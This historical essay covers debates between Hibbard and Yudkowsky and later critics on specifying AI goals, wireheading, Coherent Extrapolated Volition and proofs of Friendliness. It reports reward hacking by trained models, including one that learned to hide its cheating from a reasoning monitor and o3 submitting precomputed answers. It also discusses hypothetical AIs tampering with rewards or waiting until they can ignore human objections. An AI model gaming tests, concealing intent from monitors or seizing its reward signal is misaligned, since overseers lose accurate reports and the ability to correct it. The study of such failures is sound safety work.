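Hibbard sent three objections to the draft on 5 June. He said he had never proposed using a network like the Army's. He argued that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a recogniser more accurate than a person, and that tiny smiley faces would not fool it. He also said he had already replaced the 2001 design with a better one, which Yudkowsky ought to criticise instead.

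Yudkowsky explained the next day that the book's editors had asked him to name people who held the views he was attacking. He said that most people who had made the same mistake had done so in conversation or by email, whereas Hibbard had published his in a peer-reviewed AI journal. But the piece had appeared in *Computer Graphics*, and Hibbard had introduced it as a column. Yudkowsky added that he would have preferred to use AIXI, but explaining it would have taken too much space. He offered to print a link to Hibbard's reply.

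Yudkowsky answered that the fault in the Army's network was common to learning from labelled examples, and that a network the size of a galaxy would have made the same mistake with the same photographs. Hibbard had not described any algorithm that avoided this fault. He replied that reinforcement learning is a way of stating a problem, which many algorithms can solve, including some that nobody has invented yet. He counted evolution and the scientific method as examples, and believed that human brains work this way too.

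Hibbard was right that one crude network's failure does not show that every possible learner would fail. But his proposal needed a learner that would extend "happy person" to new cases as people would, and he could not point to one. Reinforcement learning was too broad a category to help him, since it includes learners that generalise badly as well as those that generalise well.

Hibbard (2006) put the second objection more sharply in public. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he accused Yudkowsky of assuming a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face. He thought this showed a "preference for drama over reason".

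Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could tell them apart. Any program can detect that two pictures differ by comparing their pixels, but whether both belong in the class that earns reward is a separate question that can't be answered from the pictures alone. In *Magical Categories* he noted that someone sorting works of art might well put the Mona Lisa among the smiling faces, although she is only paint. Hibbard thought it obvious that a figurine should not count because he knew what he wanted the machine to do.

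A machine may likewise know exactly what its builders meant and gain nothing by acting on it. In the example above, the planner could predict that the figurines would horrify people, and the figurines would still score 0.99. Yudkowsky remarked that nobody gives an AI its code to review and send back if it is wrong, because "the AI *is* the code". Yudkowsky's own 2001 design, unlike Hibbard's proposal, had tried to make such mistakes correctable by treating the programmers' intentions as the real goal.

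The wording of the 2001 column also weakens the charge of contradiction. Hibbard wanted relatively simple machines to do the learning and builders to install the result permanently in more complex ones. A machine built that way could have a very capable planner and a simple recogniser, and improving the planner would only make it better at finding the recogniser's mistakes.

### Learning that never stops

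In the 2004 paper that Hibbard wanted Yudkowsky to discuss, the recogniser keeps learning. One set of processes learns to recognise people and their happiness, and is rewarded when the people it currently recognises agree with its judgements. Another set learns how to act, and is rewarded when those people are happy. If the machine mistook a grimace for a smile, people could correct it, and the recogniser would change.

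Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference. He suggested that instead of figurines, the machine might make tiny molecular speakers that chirp "Yes! Good job!" He also thought it would be too late to correct a superintelligence, because a vast number of artificial smiles would outweigh people's frowns.

Hibbard's best answer was that people constantly rely on shared classifications to understand one another. A capable machine rewarded for agreeing with people would learn to classify as they do. Some cases would be disputed, but almost everyone agrees that a tiny smiley face is not a human being.

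That answer works as long as the people who agree are real. In the 2004 design, the machine counts the agreement of whatever it currently recognises as a person. Suppose it recognises only ten people. If it proposes that a talking loudspeaker is a person, all ten object and it corrects the mistake. But if eleven loudspeakers have somehow entered the recognised group, they can outvote the ten people on the next question. Continual learning therefore helps if mistakes appear one at a time while the machine is weak. It gives much less protection against a machine that foresees the objections and waits until it can ignore them.

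Hibbard proposed a stronger version of his scheme for Yudkowsky to attack. The machine would classify people and emotions as humans do and keep relearning those classifications. It would give the dead the lowest possible happiness score, so that killing unhappy people would never improve its results, and it would give unhappiness more weight than happiness. Yudkowsky compared these refinements to rearranging deck chairs on the Titanic.

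By the end, Hibbard had rejected hard-wired recognition. He was not sure it would inevitably fail, but wrote that he would intervene if anyone tried to build a superintelligence from the 2001 paper. Yudkowsky refused to drop the quotation, saying his own 2001 book was an equally legitimate example of what not to do. He could not think offhand of any positive proposal in it he would still call correct, except perhaps a passage of standard mathematics. In a footnote to the later reprint, he linked to Hibbard's reply and said the 2004 design superseded the first.

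In *Magical Categories*, Yudkowsky added a version of the disaster in which the machine recognizes smiles exactly as Hibbard would. It could still fix people's faces in permanent smiles and make copies of them. The charge of contradiction does not apply to this machine, because it classifies every face correctly.

### What Hibbard later conceded

Hibbard later accepted a similar point, though about real people changed by a machine rather than figurines. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) acknowledged that his machine would alter people to make them easier to satisfy. In *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, Hibbard (2014) quoted his original proposal and wrote that it might lead AIs to "alter humans to increase their expressions of happiness". His illustration shows a machine that gets reward for helping a man, then operates on the man's brain so that the reward comes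 whether it helps or not. He traced the problem to Hutter and to Daniel Dewey, who had written about reinforcement learners in 2011.

By then Hibbard was working on formal versions of these problems. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, discussed a "delusion box", an idea from Mark Ring and Laurent Orseau. The box lets an agent rewrite its own observations, so that it sees the highest reward whatever is happening outside. Let *P* be the agent's estimate of the probability that such a box exists, and *r* the average reward it can get without using the box. Using the box is worth at least *P*, since it pays 1 if it exists. Doing without it is worth at most

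r × P + (1 − P)

because the agent can earn no more than 1 if there is no box. The agent is sure to prefer the box when *P* exceeds 1 ÷ (2 − *r*). If *r* is 0.8, that happens at about 0.83, and an agent that explores its surroundings can become more certain than that.

Hibbard's remedy was to calculate reward from the agent's model of the world instead of from its observations. He used his dogs as an example. They were out of sight in the kitchen, but he cared how they were and judged from what he knew that they were reasonably happy. A film on television would give his eyes and ears false information, but it would not change his beliefs about the dogs. Similarly, a machine that put a picture of smiling people in front of its own camera would gain no reward, because its model would show that nobody was any happier.

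The agent still has to find people in a model it has learned itself. Hibbard suggested giving it descriptions, images and recordings to match against parts of the model. He recognised that they might match nothing, in which case the agent would fail or keep looking. They might also match the wrong thing, which would bring back the problem of the figurines.

*Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) disputes how much the remedy achieves, because a reward that depends on the state of the world can still favour tampering. In its counterexample, the definition of reward includes the reading after any tampering, so the agent does best by fixing that reading at 1. The reward function therefore has to be chosen to rule out tampering. A footnote records Hibbard's reply that his own functions were different in spirit.

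To stop a machine from altering people, Hibbard changed whose judgement counts. In his 2014 book, the machine predicts how each person alive now would rate a possible future, and averages the ratings:

U(future) = (1/n) × Σ v(person now, future)

Suppose a woman today would rate an ordinary prosperous future 0.8 and a future in which a machine has rewired her brain 0.05. After the rewiring, she would rate the second future 1.0. A machine that used her later rating would rewire her brain, but one that uses her present rating would not. The sum also covers only people who already exist, so creating new people who are easily pleased would not increase it.

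Hibbard did not want to fix today's opinions permanently, and asked whether anyone would want the present world run by the prejudices of past centuries. He had the machine update its record of people's values at intervals, though he admitted that this might carry risks. Nobody could answer questions about so many futures, so the ratings come from the machine's model of each person. If that model wrongly gives some strange future a rating of 0.99, a planner searching for high ratings will choose it for the same reason that the earlier machine chose figurines. Hibbard assumed that a system more capable than humans would model their values accurately.

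Hibbard's relations with Yudkowsky's institute, SIAI, improved in the meantime. In *"Human Compatible" and "Avoiding Unintended AI Behaviors"*, Hibbard (2019) recalled that SIAI had given his 2012 conference paper its prize for the best work on AGI safety. The title page of his 2014 book lists the institute as one of his two affiliations.

### Reward hacking in trained systems

Researchers now use the term reward hacking for earning a high score in a way that the scoring's designers did not want. Developers train language models partly by reinforcement learning, with rewards that may come from automatic tests or from another network that has learned to predict which answers people will approve of. That network serves the same purpose as Hibbard's recogniser, but it predicts approval instead of recognising happiness.

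Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported reward hacking during training in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They rewarded a model for writing programs that passed tests, and it learned to make a program quit early in a way that the testing software recorded as a pass. The model often wrote out its plan in its reasoning before acting, so a second model that read the reasoning could catch the cheating. When the researchers penalised such reasoning, the model learned over prolonged training to hide its intentions while it continued to cheat.

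METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, found similar behaviour outside training. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes how OpenAI's o3, asked to speed up a piece of code, found the answer that the scoring program had already calculated and submitted it. When METR asked the models about such tactics, they correctly answered that users did not want them. Hibbard had called it inconsistent to imagine a highly capable machine pursuing something its makers plainly did not mean, but these systems did something close to that on a small scale.

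Reward hacking also makes scores harder to interpret. Suppose a model attempts 100 programming tasks, solves 40 properly and passes another 30 by tampering with the tests. Its success rate is 40 per cent if the evaluators count cheating as failure and 70 per cent if they count it as success. If a later version solves the same 40 and cheats on 50, the second figure rises to 90 per cent, although the model is no better at the tasks.

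The figurine example applies less well to the models that Baker's team and METR studied. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing before anyone rewards them, and they classify ordinary things much as people do, roughly as Hibbard expected of a capable learner. The cheating described here exploited testing software and did not depend on a model confusing one kind of object with another. It is also not proof that a model values high scores the way the smiling-faces machine values smiles. A model may have learned a habit of passing tests by any available means, without any goal of controlling the tests or gathering resources to produce more passes.

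The timing also differs, because Yudkowsky expected a machine trained in this way to appear to work until it was too powerful to stop. In 2003 he called the result "a nice, invisible, silent kill". The recent models cheated while people could still examine their work, mark it as a failure and change the tests. That gives some support to Goertzel's hope of learning from weaker systems, but the OpenAI experiment is a reason for caution about relying on that hope, since the penalty did more to hide the cheating than to stop it.

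## Whether human values must be specified exactly, and whether they can be, 2004 onward

Hibbard and Yudkowsky had argued about one value, happiness, and one way of teaching it to a machine. Yudkowsky thought the difficulty applied to human values in general. He believed that a powerful machine would do terrible harm if its goal captured only part of what people care about, and that no programmer could write down all of it. Between 2004 and 2009 he explained why, and proposed a way to build a powerful machine without writing down human morality.

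### Two ways to fail

In his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) distinguished philosophical failure from technical failure. In a philosophical failure, the programmer chooses the wrong goal, so a machine that does exactly what he intended still produces something he would regret. In a technical failure, the code does not do what the programmer believes it does, as when a system meant to recognise smiling people also rewards figurines.

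His example of a philosophical failure is an AI that someone programs to bring about communism, mistakenly coding a means instead of an end. Many early communists were idealists who expected shorter hours and happier workers. They made a value judgement that this result would be good and a prediction that communism would produce it, and the prediction was wrong. An AI with communism as its goal would have no reason to change course when the workers turned out to be miserable, but an AI with the goal of improving their lives would.

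Yudkowsky compared this with astronomy. Programmers who believed the Sun orbits the Earth could still build an AI that discovered the truth, provided they programmed it to reason well from evidence and did not write their astronomy into it. Similarly, a programmer who codes particular chess moves gets a machine that plays no better than he does. If he codes a search for winning moves, the machine can beat him, but he can no longer predict how it will play.

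This advice makes it very important to state the end correctly. Programmers would all like to have an instruction they call DWIM, for "Do What I Mean", and Yudkowsky thought writing it would be a major technical problem. If a builder defined it as maximising the programmer's satisfaction with the code, a superintelligence might rewrite the programmer's brain until he was perfectly satisfied.

### The burning building

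In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagined an Outcome Pump, a device with a tiny time machine but no mind or understanding of its user. The user sets the probability that the device will reset time after each possible outcome, and only histories without a reset actually happen. If the chance of a reset is 99 per cent after heads and 1 per cent after tails, a fair coin will come up tails 99 times in 100.

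The user's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. He shows the device her photograph and sets it to favour outcomes in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. He reaches for a button that registers regret, but a burning beam falls on him before he can press it, because the device also makes pressing that button very unlikely.

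The result depends on how strongly the device favours greater distance. Suppose firefighters have one chance in ten of carrying her 30 metres away, and an explosion that throws her 200 metres has one chance in ten thousand. Without the device, the rescue is a thousand times as likely as the explosion. If the device favours the greater distance by a factor of ten, the rescue is still a hundred times as likely. If the factor is ten thousand, the explosion becomes ten times as likely as the rescue. A weak device will therefore mostly deliver ordinary outcomes, and Yudkowsky counted weak genies as a separate case. His argument concerns machines strong enough to cause events that hardly ever happen unaided.

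The user could add a rule against explosions, but then his mother might fall from a window and break her neck. He would have to forbid that too, along with every other path to a bad result. He wants her alive, uninjured and not terrified. He would accept the family dog's death to save her, but not a neighbour's, and he might hesitate if the person who died were a convicted murderer. Since he cannot foresee which of these judgements will be relevant to the device's plan, Yudkowsky concluded that there is "no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality".

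He described the size of that morality as its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. A brain is finite, so some finite program would reproduce all of a person's judgements. He argued that the program would still be long, because people value many things that do not reduce to happiness or to having children. In his view, the only safe genie is one that already shares all the user's standards, so the user would not need to word a wish for it.

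### One value left out

In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky argued that there are certain values whose omission, even one at a time from a long list, would ruin everything. He imagined a mind with nearly all human values except boredom, the desire not to do the same thing over and over. It would find the best possible experience and repeat it until the end of time.

Suppose the best experience is worth 10 the first time, and for a human each repetition is worth half as much as the one before. In 100 hours a person could have 100 different experiences worth 6 each, for a total of 600. Repeating the best one for 100 hours would be worth 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on, which never reaches 20. The mind without boredom counts every repetition at the full 10, so it values repetition at 1,000 and variety at 600, and chooses repetition. It agrees with humans about how good each experience is the first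 time, but its choice destroys about 97 per cent of the value those hours could have had for a human. Over a million hours the loss is greater still, because the human total for repetition stays below 20.

Boredom has this effect because it governs how much other things are worth. Yudkowsky gave two more examples. One mind values the feeling of having made a discovery or helped a friend, but not whether it really has, so it spends eternity enjoying the feeling without doing either. Another makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. He was not sure that such a mind was possible. In *In Praise of Boredom*, also from January 2009, he named sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three qualities without which the future would lose most of its value, though he called making such a list a fool's errand.

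An obvious objection is that any successful mind would need something like boredom, because it has to explore to learn. Yudkowsky answered that it would need only a limited amount of exploration. A diner who wants the best meals might try thirty restaurants and then eat at the best one every night from then on. Later critics replied that a mind facing an unfamiliar universe would always have more to learn. That would keep it gathering information, but only as a means to its other goals, and it would stop when more information no longer helped it reach them.

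Hanson read the whole series of essays and still rejected the conclusion. In *What is human morals and metamorals?*, the discussion that followed the essay, he asked whether Yudkowsky thought the universe had been terribly lucky to produce human-like values. Yudkowsky replied that the outcome looks lucky only because people judge it by the values it gave them. He roughly estimated that an evolved alien species would probably have something like pleasure and pain, had a middling chance of human boredom and was unlikely to have a sense of humour. For a paperclip-making machine built by careless humans, he put the chance of something like pleasure and pain at middling, and the chances of human boredom and a sense of humour at low.

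Another participant compared human values to the chess computer Deep Blue, which judged positions using about 8,000 features. If someone deleted them all, engineers could work out a new set from the aim of winning at chess. On this view, human values are also details that serve some simpler aim, and a later mind could reconstruct them. Someone replied in the same discussion that people care about the details themselves, not the aim they evolved to serve, and that nobody can recover those details from a description of reproductive success.

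Others doubted that one flawed goal would shape the whole future. That would require a single machine to gain and keep an overwhelming advantage, and among many competing minds no single set of values would fully determine the outcome. The argument from the fragility of value therefore depends partly on a hard takeoff, or on some other route to one dominant system. But competition might not preserve what people care about, since it favours whatever helps a mind compete.

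### Coherent Extrapolated Volition

By the time he wrote these essays, Yudkowsky had already proposed a way to avoid writing a complete morality. Under Coherent Extrapolated Volition (CEV), programmers would build an AI that works out what humanity would want, and would then let the answer determine what happens next. He thought choosing what to ask a Friendly AI for was much easier than designing any goal framework that did what its programmer believed it would do and did not kill everyone. He warned that arguing about what to ask for was easy, fun and distracting.

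The AI starts from the wishes of everyone alive, then about six billion people, and the programmers' wishes count for no more than anyone else's. The AI distinguishes each person's decision from their volition. For example, Fred asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, but the diamond is in box B. His decision is box A, but his volition is box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was.

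The AI then extrapolates, which means that it predicts what each person would want under better conditions. Yudkowsky listed several:

- **Knew more.** Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- **Thought faster.** Someone who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes finds a simpler way after another week's thought.
- **Were more the people they wished they were.** Fred decides to kill Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. In fact he hates Steve, believes that hatred never justifies killing, and hopes to become someone who hates nobody. With less hatred he would be horrified by his decision, so the AI does not count the killing as part of his volition.
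- **Had grown up farther together.** People change through contact with one another, so the AI models them in company and not as if each had spent the years in a padded cell.

The AI also asks which of their desires people would want it to include, and how they would want it to interpret the result.

Three quantities measure how far a prediction can be trusted. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when Fred has a 30 per cent chance of wanting a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when he would refuse the banana if he had it and complain if he didn't. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the predicted wish to the present Fred. He would accept the news about the diamond at once, but a wish he would form only after years of education might make no sense to him.

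Where people's extrapolated wishes conflict, the AI gives more weight to those that are strong and consistent, so a firm objection from 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled preference among 60 per cent. Yudkowsky gave no formula, but one could, for example, multiply each group's share of humanity by the strength of its wish on a scale from 0 to 1. If the minority's strength were 0.9 and the majority's 0.1, the minority would score 0.09 and the majority 0.06.

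He also wanted the AI to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody can now understand. The AI should not fill everyone's life with cheesecake on that evidence, but it probably should stop people from destroying all the cheesecakes. Where the future depends on choices humanity has not yet made, the AI should leave the options open. If the predictions are too chaotic to use, a young AI should call a programmer or shut itself down.

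CEV was meant only as a starting point. Once the AI could predict humanity's wishes well enough, it would replace CEV with whatever it predicted humanity would want instead, which might be a better version of CEV, a constitution, or no AI at all. Two days after writing the essay, Yudkowsky decided that his rules for weighing disagreement might make this replacement too difficult, because even a decision to stop compromising would require people to compromise. He moved those rules to a list of features that humanity might choose later. He added that he might scrap the whole theory in 2005.

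He had several reasons for not letting programmers write the morality themselves. The most technical concerns what they would leave out. He imagined that human motives were a sum of 245 parts,

U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x)

and that programmers had managed to copy the first ten into a machine. It would then disregard the other 235. Suppose one future scores 0.90 for safety and 0.80 for liberty, and another scores 0.91 for safety and 0 for liberty. A machine that values only safety picks the future without liberty, for a gain of a hundredth of a point.

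The remaining reasons concern fairness and moral progress. Programmers have no special right to decide for everyone, and people who expected them to do so would have a motive to fight over who the programmers were. The programmers' moral opinions may also be wrong. Earlier generations saw nothing wrong with slavery, and Yudkowsky suspected that some ordinary practice of his own time would horrify later generations. He complained that everyone had a short list of great moral principles for AI and nobody had asked what would happen if the list was wrong.

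The programmers would still have a great deal of influence, because they would have to define what counts as knowing more or being a better person, and the AI would judge any replacement by that definition. Yudkowsky admitted that different reasonable definitions might lead to different final results. CEV also relies on people's extrapolated wishes agreeing to a useful extent. A reader of *Value is Fragile* doubted this, and expected to find some average of extrapolated human moralities horrifying, though better than a galaxy of paperclips. Yudkowsky predicted that the reader would not want to stay horrified for very long.

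### Hibbard's critique of December 2005

Hibbard thought that the new theory improved on SIAI's earlier guidelines but expected the extrapolation to fail. He argued that a prediction of humanity's wishes is a probability distribution over many possible futures, and that there may be no single set of wishes that fits them all. Nor does anyone have a settled account of the laws of physics on which to base the prediction. The essay's answer is to have the AI measure this uncertainty ("spread") and act only where the predictions agree. Near-complete agreement is enough, for example on not wanting a plague.

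That answer does not address Hibbard's next point. If the AI finds too little agreement and shuts down, people are safe from that AI, but nothing prevents another group from building a superintelligence by a different method. He also thought SIAI was unlikely to be first, given competitors such as Google, IBM and the American defence department.

Hibbard also asked what would motivate the AI while it was learning enough to extrapolate anyone's wishes. By his account, SIAI said the AI would need no values at this stage because it would be a non-sentient "really powerful optimization process". Hibbard, who still held that intelligence depends on reinforcement learning, replied that intelligence without it might be too inefficient to exist. Calling the system non-sentient does not answer his question, since an optimiser must optimise something. The 2004 essay says only that programmers would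 choose and teach a generally intelligent AI to do the extrapolating.

He also repeated his complaint that SIAI mixed its theory of intelligence with its theory of safety, since any intelligent system has to predict the future. Without the prediction, he thought, CEV resembled his own plan for machines that maximise human happiness over the long term. But suppose a man would be happiest with a comforting lie, yet would choose the truth if he understood the situation. A machine that maximised happiness would tell him the lie, while one that followed CEV would tell him the truth.

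Hibbard preferred continuing interaction between people and machines to having the AI compute a wish once and treat it as final. Yudkowsky had tried to avoid that finality by letting humanity replace the system, but the replacement would follow the AI's prediction of what people want rather than direct interaction with them.

### Whether anyone could prove an AI Friendly

SIAI hoped to prove mathematically that an AI's goal would stay the same while the AI rewrote itself. Hibbard objected, citing Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unproved. He added the physicist Roger Penrose's argument that a machine based on such a system must be less capable than a human, and concluded that an AI about which people could prove things would be weak.

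Gödel's theorem shows that some truths cannot be proved in a given system, but not that the claim SIAI wanted to prove is one of them. Proving something about a program also doesn't limit the program to the reasoning used in the proof. A programmer can prove that a chess program never makes an illegal move, and the program may still play far better than the programmer. Hibbard's complaint that SIAI had published no details of its plan was harder to answer, because without them nobody could tell whether the proof it wanted was possible.

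Legg made a more precise argument. In 2006 he thought he had sketched a proof that nobody could prove a powerful AI to be Friendly, but it did not hold up. A related result about prediction held up and became part of his 2008 thesis. It concerns predictors, programs that read a sequence of zeros and ones and guess what comes next. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

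For any predictor *p*, there is a sequence that always does the opposite of what *p* expects:

xₖ₊₁ = 1 − p(x₁ … xₖ)

The predictor gets every digit wrong. A program that generates this sequence needs only a copy of *p* and a few extra lines, so the sequence is hardly more complex than *p* itself. Write K for Kolmogorov complexity and *c* for the length of the extra lines. A predictor that learns every sequence of complexity up to *n* must then satisfy

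K(p) > n − c

because otherwise its own opposite would be among the sequences it has to learn. Powerful predictors are therefore necessarily complex, however much computing time they have.

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin had shown that every consistent formal system has a limit, *L*, and cannot prove that any particular program's complexity exceeds *L*. A proof that a predictor *p* learns every sequence of complexity up to *n* would also prove that the predictor's own complexity, K(p), is greater than n − c, where c is a constant. No such proof can exist once n − c exceeds *L*. Legg concluded that very powerful predictors exist, but that mathematicians cannot discover them by proving that they work.

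This applies to Friendliness if a Friendly AI must be powerful to protect people from accidents, enemies and other machines. A proof that it will succeed must then include a proof that it is powerful, and no such proof exists beyond a certain level.

The usual reply is that mathematicians can assume the AI is powerful and try to prove only that it is safe. Similarly, an engineer can prove that a traffic controller never shows green to two crossing roads without proving that it keeps delays short. Legg's result does not rule out SIAI's planned proof, which was about what the AI would continue trying to do. But it does count against any guarantee that the AI will actually benefit people, and benefiting people was part of Yudkowsky's definition of Friendliness. Goertzel doubted, for separate reasons, that such proofs were achievable.

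### Karnofsky's objection

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published a long critique of SIAI in May 2012. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1* reproduces its opening argument. Karnofsky asked readers to suppose that SIAI had built a superintelligence, had a formal argument that its goals were Friendly, and had asked 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people to check that argument. He put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90 per cent if SIAI then switched the machine on.

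Karnofsky admitted that he had no tight argument for the figure. He quoted Wei Dai's observation that cryptographers often prove a scheme secure, then find a mistake in the proof or in their formal definition of security. Cryptographers had been refining their methods for decades, and the builders of a Friendly AI would not have that long. Karnofsky added that the programmers' values might be catastrophic even if the definition expressed them perfectly. Or the values might be fine but the AI's model of the world faulty, in a way that appeared only after the AI had changed its surroundings.

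These dangers combine. If the proof, the formal definition, the chosen values and the AI's model of the world each had an independent 56 per cent chance of being right, all four would be right about one time in ten. SIAI itself had insisted that a small error in any of the four could be fatal. Karnofsky's main intuition was that complex plans usually fail without feedback, and this plan would get none before the decisive trial.

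Readers replied that SIAI already knew Friendliness was difficult, and that not attempting it was worse. If a project without a theory has one chance in a thousand of a good result, a project with one chance in ten is a hundred times as likely to get one. That comparison is sound if someone is about to build a superintelligence anyway, but it gives no reason to build one if people can wait or build a safer kind of machine.

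Karnofsky proposed "tools", which would answer questions and leave people to act, as an alternative to "agents", which act by themselves. Yudkowsky answered that a very powerful adviser raises much the same problem, because it has to know and care about what people value to give advice they can safely follow.

Some readers feared that a nearly Friendly AI could be worse than an indifferent one, since it would keep people alive under conditions worse than death. One wrote that the easiest way to build an evil AI would be to try to build a Friendly one and get a sign wrong. Yudkowsky thought such outcomes unlikely, and replied that "Most math kills you quietly, neatly, and cleanly". *Relitigating the race to build friendly AI*, a later discussion on the Alignment Forum, includes the further criticism that even if the technical problem turned out to be easy, a small project would still have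 to settle deep questions of ethics for itself, and its leading members would be in a position to seize enormous power. The project would probably also impose a grave risk on a world that had not agreed to it.

### Understanding values and adopting them

Large language models changed the argument because they can discuss moral questions in ordinary language and usually judge everyday cases much as people do. A model asked about the burning building will answer that blowing it up is a terrible way to rescue anyone. Some people took this as a refutation of the early writings on Friendly AI. Whether it is depends on whether those writings claimed that a machine might fail to understand human values, or that it might understand them perfectly and still not adopt them.

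Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher, had attacked the early writings on this ground before such models existed. His paper *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* describes an AI that forcibly rewires everyone's brain to make them happy. He wrote that people would call a human insane for proposing this, so it was strange to call the machine superintelligent. He thought that an AI so confused about its instructions would be too confused to be dangerous. Rob Bensinger, who later worked for Yudkowsky's institute, had answered him in 2013. Bensinger wrote that a superintelligence would know what its makers meant. But he argued that they have to give it goals before it is clever enough to help them, and that it will have no reason to replace those goals with better ones later.

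In October 2023 Matthew Barnett made a more careful criticism on LessWrong. He argued that writers at Yudkowsky's institute had expected great difficulty in producing an explicit function that judges outcomes as people would, and that GPT-4, released that March, came close to being such a function. In his view, builders could therefore point a machine at a usable account of human values, which was evidence that the problem was easier than those writers had thought. He did not accuse the institute of having said that a superintelligence would be unable to understand human values.

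Yudkowsky and Bensinger disagreed. Yudkowsky replied that putting human values into a machine's predictions is different from putting them into its preferences, and that he had always been talking about preferences. In May 2024 he added a note to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, complaining that people were misrepresenting it. He said the essay was about how complex human values are, which matters for what builders must get a superintelligence to want, and not about what a superintelligence could predict or understand.

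Yudkowsky's early texts mostly support him. The Outcome Pump has no understanding, so his story about it cannot show that an intelligent machine would misunderstand people. In *Value is Fragile* he wrote that human values would not appear from nowhere to overrule a paperclip maximiser's goal, which is a claim about the machine's goals rather than its understanding. CEV could not work unless an AI became extremely good at understanding people. In the 2008 chapter he considered the objection that the AI would surely know what its makers meant, and replied that knowing this would not make it care. In *Magical Categories*, too, he accepted that a superintelligence could tell a smiley face from a person.

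Some passages are closer to the other claim, that machines would lack common sense, and readers who came away thinking so had some grounds for it. In 2003 Yudkowsky told Hibbard that a company's AI would not understand its instructions as the company did. In the essay on CEV he wrote that commandments only make sense to someone who is already human, and that programmers who supplied them would not be supplying the emotions needed for a common-sense reading. *Value is complex and fragile*, a popular 2012 retelling of the argument, says that an alien kind of mind "wouldn't know what not to do".

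Barnett criticises another assumption of the early writers, that builders would have to fix an AI's goals before it understood much about people. Language models came to understand ordinary human judgements well while they were still far too weak to take over anything, so builders can use that understanding in training, for example by having one model grade another's behaviour. This is evidence against the view that a programmer has to write down every value by hand.

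This is weaker evidence that a machine will act on what it understands. The models that METR tested in 2025 cheated even though they could say that users did not want them to. Yudkowsky has also replied that nobody can attach a function to an AI directly. He argues that the function has to exist as something physical, such as a person pressing a button, and that an AI could seize control of that, as he had said AIXI would.

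Even if nobody tampers with it, a language model that judges plans may fail when a planner searches through enough of them. Suppose that the model gives good plans a score of 0.95 but mistakenly gives 0.99 to one bad plan in every 10,000. If nearly all possible plans are bad, a planner that picks the highest-scoring of 100 has about a 1 per cent chance of encountering such a mistake. A planner that picks the highest-scoring of a million will encounter about a hundred and choose one of them. The models have been shown to agree with people about everyday cases, but that is weak evidence of how they would judge the rare cases that a powerful search would find.

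The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer argues that people would find it hard to give sensible instructions to an AI far more intelligent than themselves. This difficulty would remain even if the AI understood and obeyed them. A ruler, for example, could still ask it for communism. Conitzer leaves aside whether the AI would want to follow the instructions and, for the most part, whether it would take them too literally.

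## Hobby projects and the advice to stop, 2007 to 2010

Yudkowsky's argument about values applied as much to a programmer working alone in the evenings as to Goertzel's company, provided that the programmer succeeded. By 2009 many amateur programmers were reading LessWrong, where Yudkowsky's essays had made artificial minds a regular topic. In two discussions on the site, some who wanted to write code asked for help and were accused of recklessness.

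### What EURISKO did

In the post *Let's reimplement EURISKO!* (2009), a programmer in Russia who used the name cousin_it asked the site's programmers to write an open-source version of EURISKO that anyone could run. Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had written the original in the early 1980s, and Yudkowsky had called it perhaps the most sophisticated self-improving AI ever built. Cousin_it found it laughable that nobody had reproduced such a result in almost thirty years.

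EURISKO grew out of Lenat's earlier program AM, which began with the idea of a set and some rules about what is interesting. AM arrived at counting, addition, multiplication, prime numbers and the Goldbach Conjecture. It relied on heuristics, which are rules of thumb for finding new ideas. One such rule might be to give an operation on two numbers the same number twice, so that addition becomes doubling and multiplication becomes squaring.

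Lenat (1983), in *EURISKO*, attributed AM's eventual failure to its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. His remedy was to have the program explore heuristics as another field. For example, if the rule above gave a useful result for only one operation in fifty, the program could try a narrower rule for operations that had already proved useful.

According to a reader who had studied the papers, EURISKO did poorly until Lenat gave it a vocabulary close to its subject, so that interesting statements were short. A program with 20 basic operations can try all 8,000 possible sequences of three steps, but there are about ten trillion sequences of ten steps, so it will probably never reach a good idea that takes ten steps to express.

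EURISKO's best-known success was in Traveller, a science-fiction role-playing game with a tournament in which players designed fleets of warships. Lenat entered with its help and won two years in a row, the second time under changed rules. Readers of the thread also recalled a failure, which was an early and harmless case of reward hacking. EURISKO gave its heuristics credit for discoveries, and some came to specialise in getting credit for what others had found.

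Lenat had not released the source code, and readers disagreed about how much of this to believe. One of them, asciilifeform, suspected a "mechanical Turk", after the eighteenth-century chess machine with a man hidden inside. Others thought the program was real but that Lenat had done much of the work. On this view, AM had gone through many mathematical statements, and Lenat had picked out the important ones. EURISKO might have been a good simulator that let him try out fleets, in a tournament where perhaps no one else used a computer. But Traveller had obsessive players, and a newcomer was unlikely to beat them twice without some unusual advantage.

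A later post, *Replicating Douglas Lenat’s Traveller TCS win with publicly-known techniques* (2013), proposed investigating EURISKO's win without rebuilding the program, by testing whether published methods could also produce a winning fleet. If they could, the win would be weak evidence that Lenat's program had any special power. Much later, commenters on the 2009 thread reported that the source code had been found in public archives and was running again. That makes outright fraud hard to believe, but it does not show how much Lenat steered the program.

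### Precise and ad hoc self-modification

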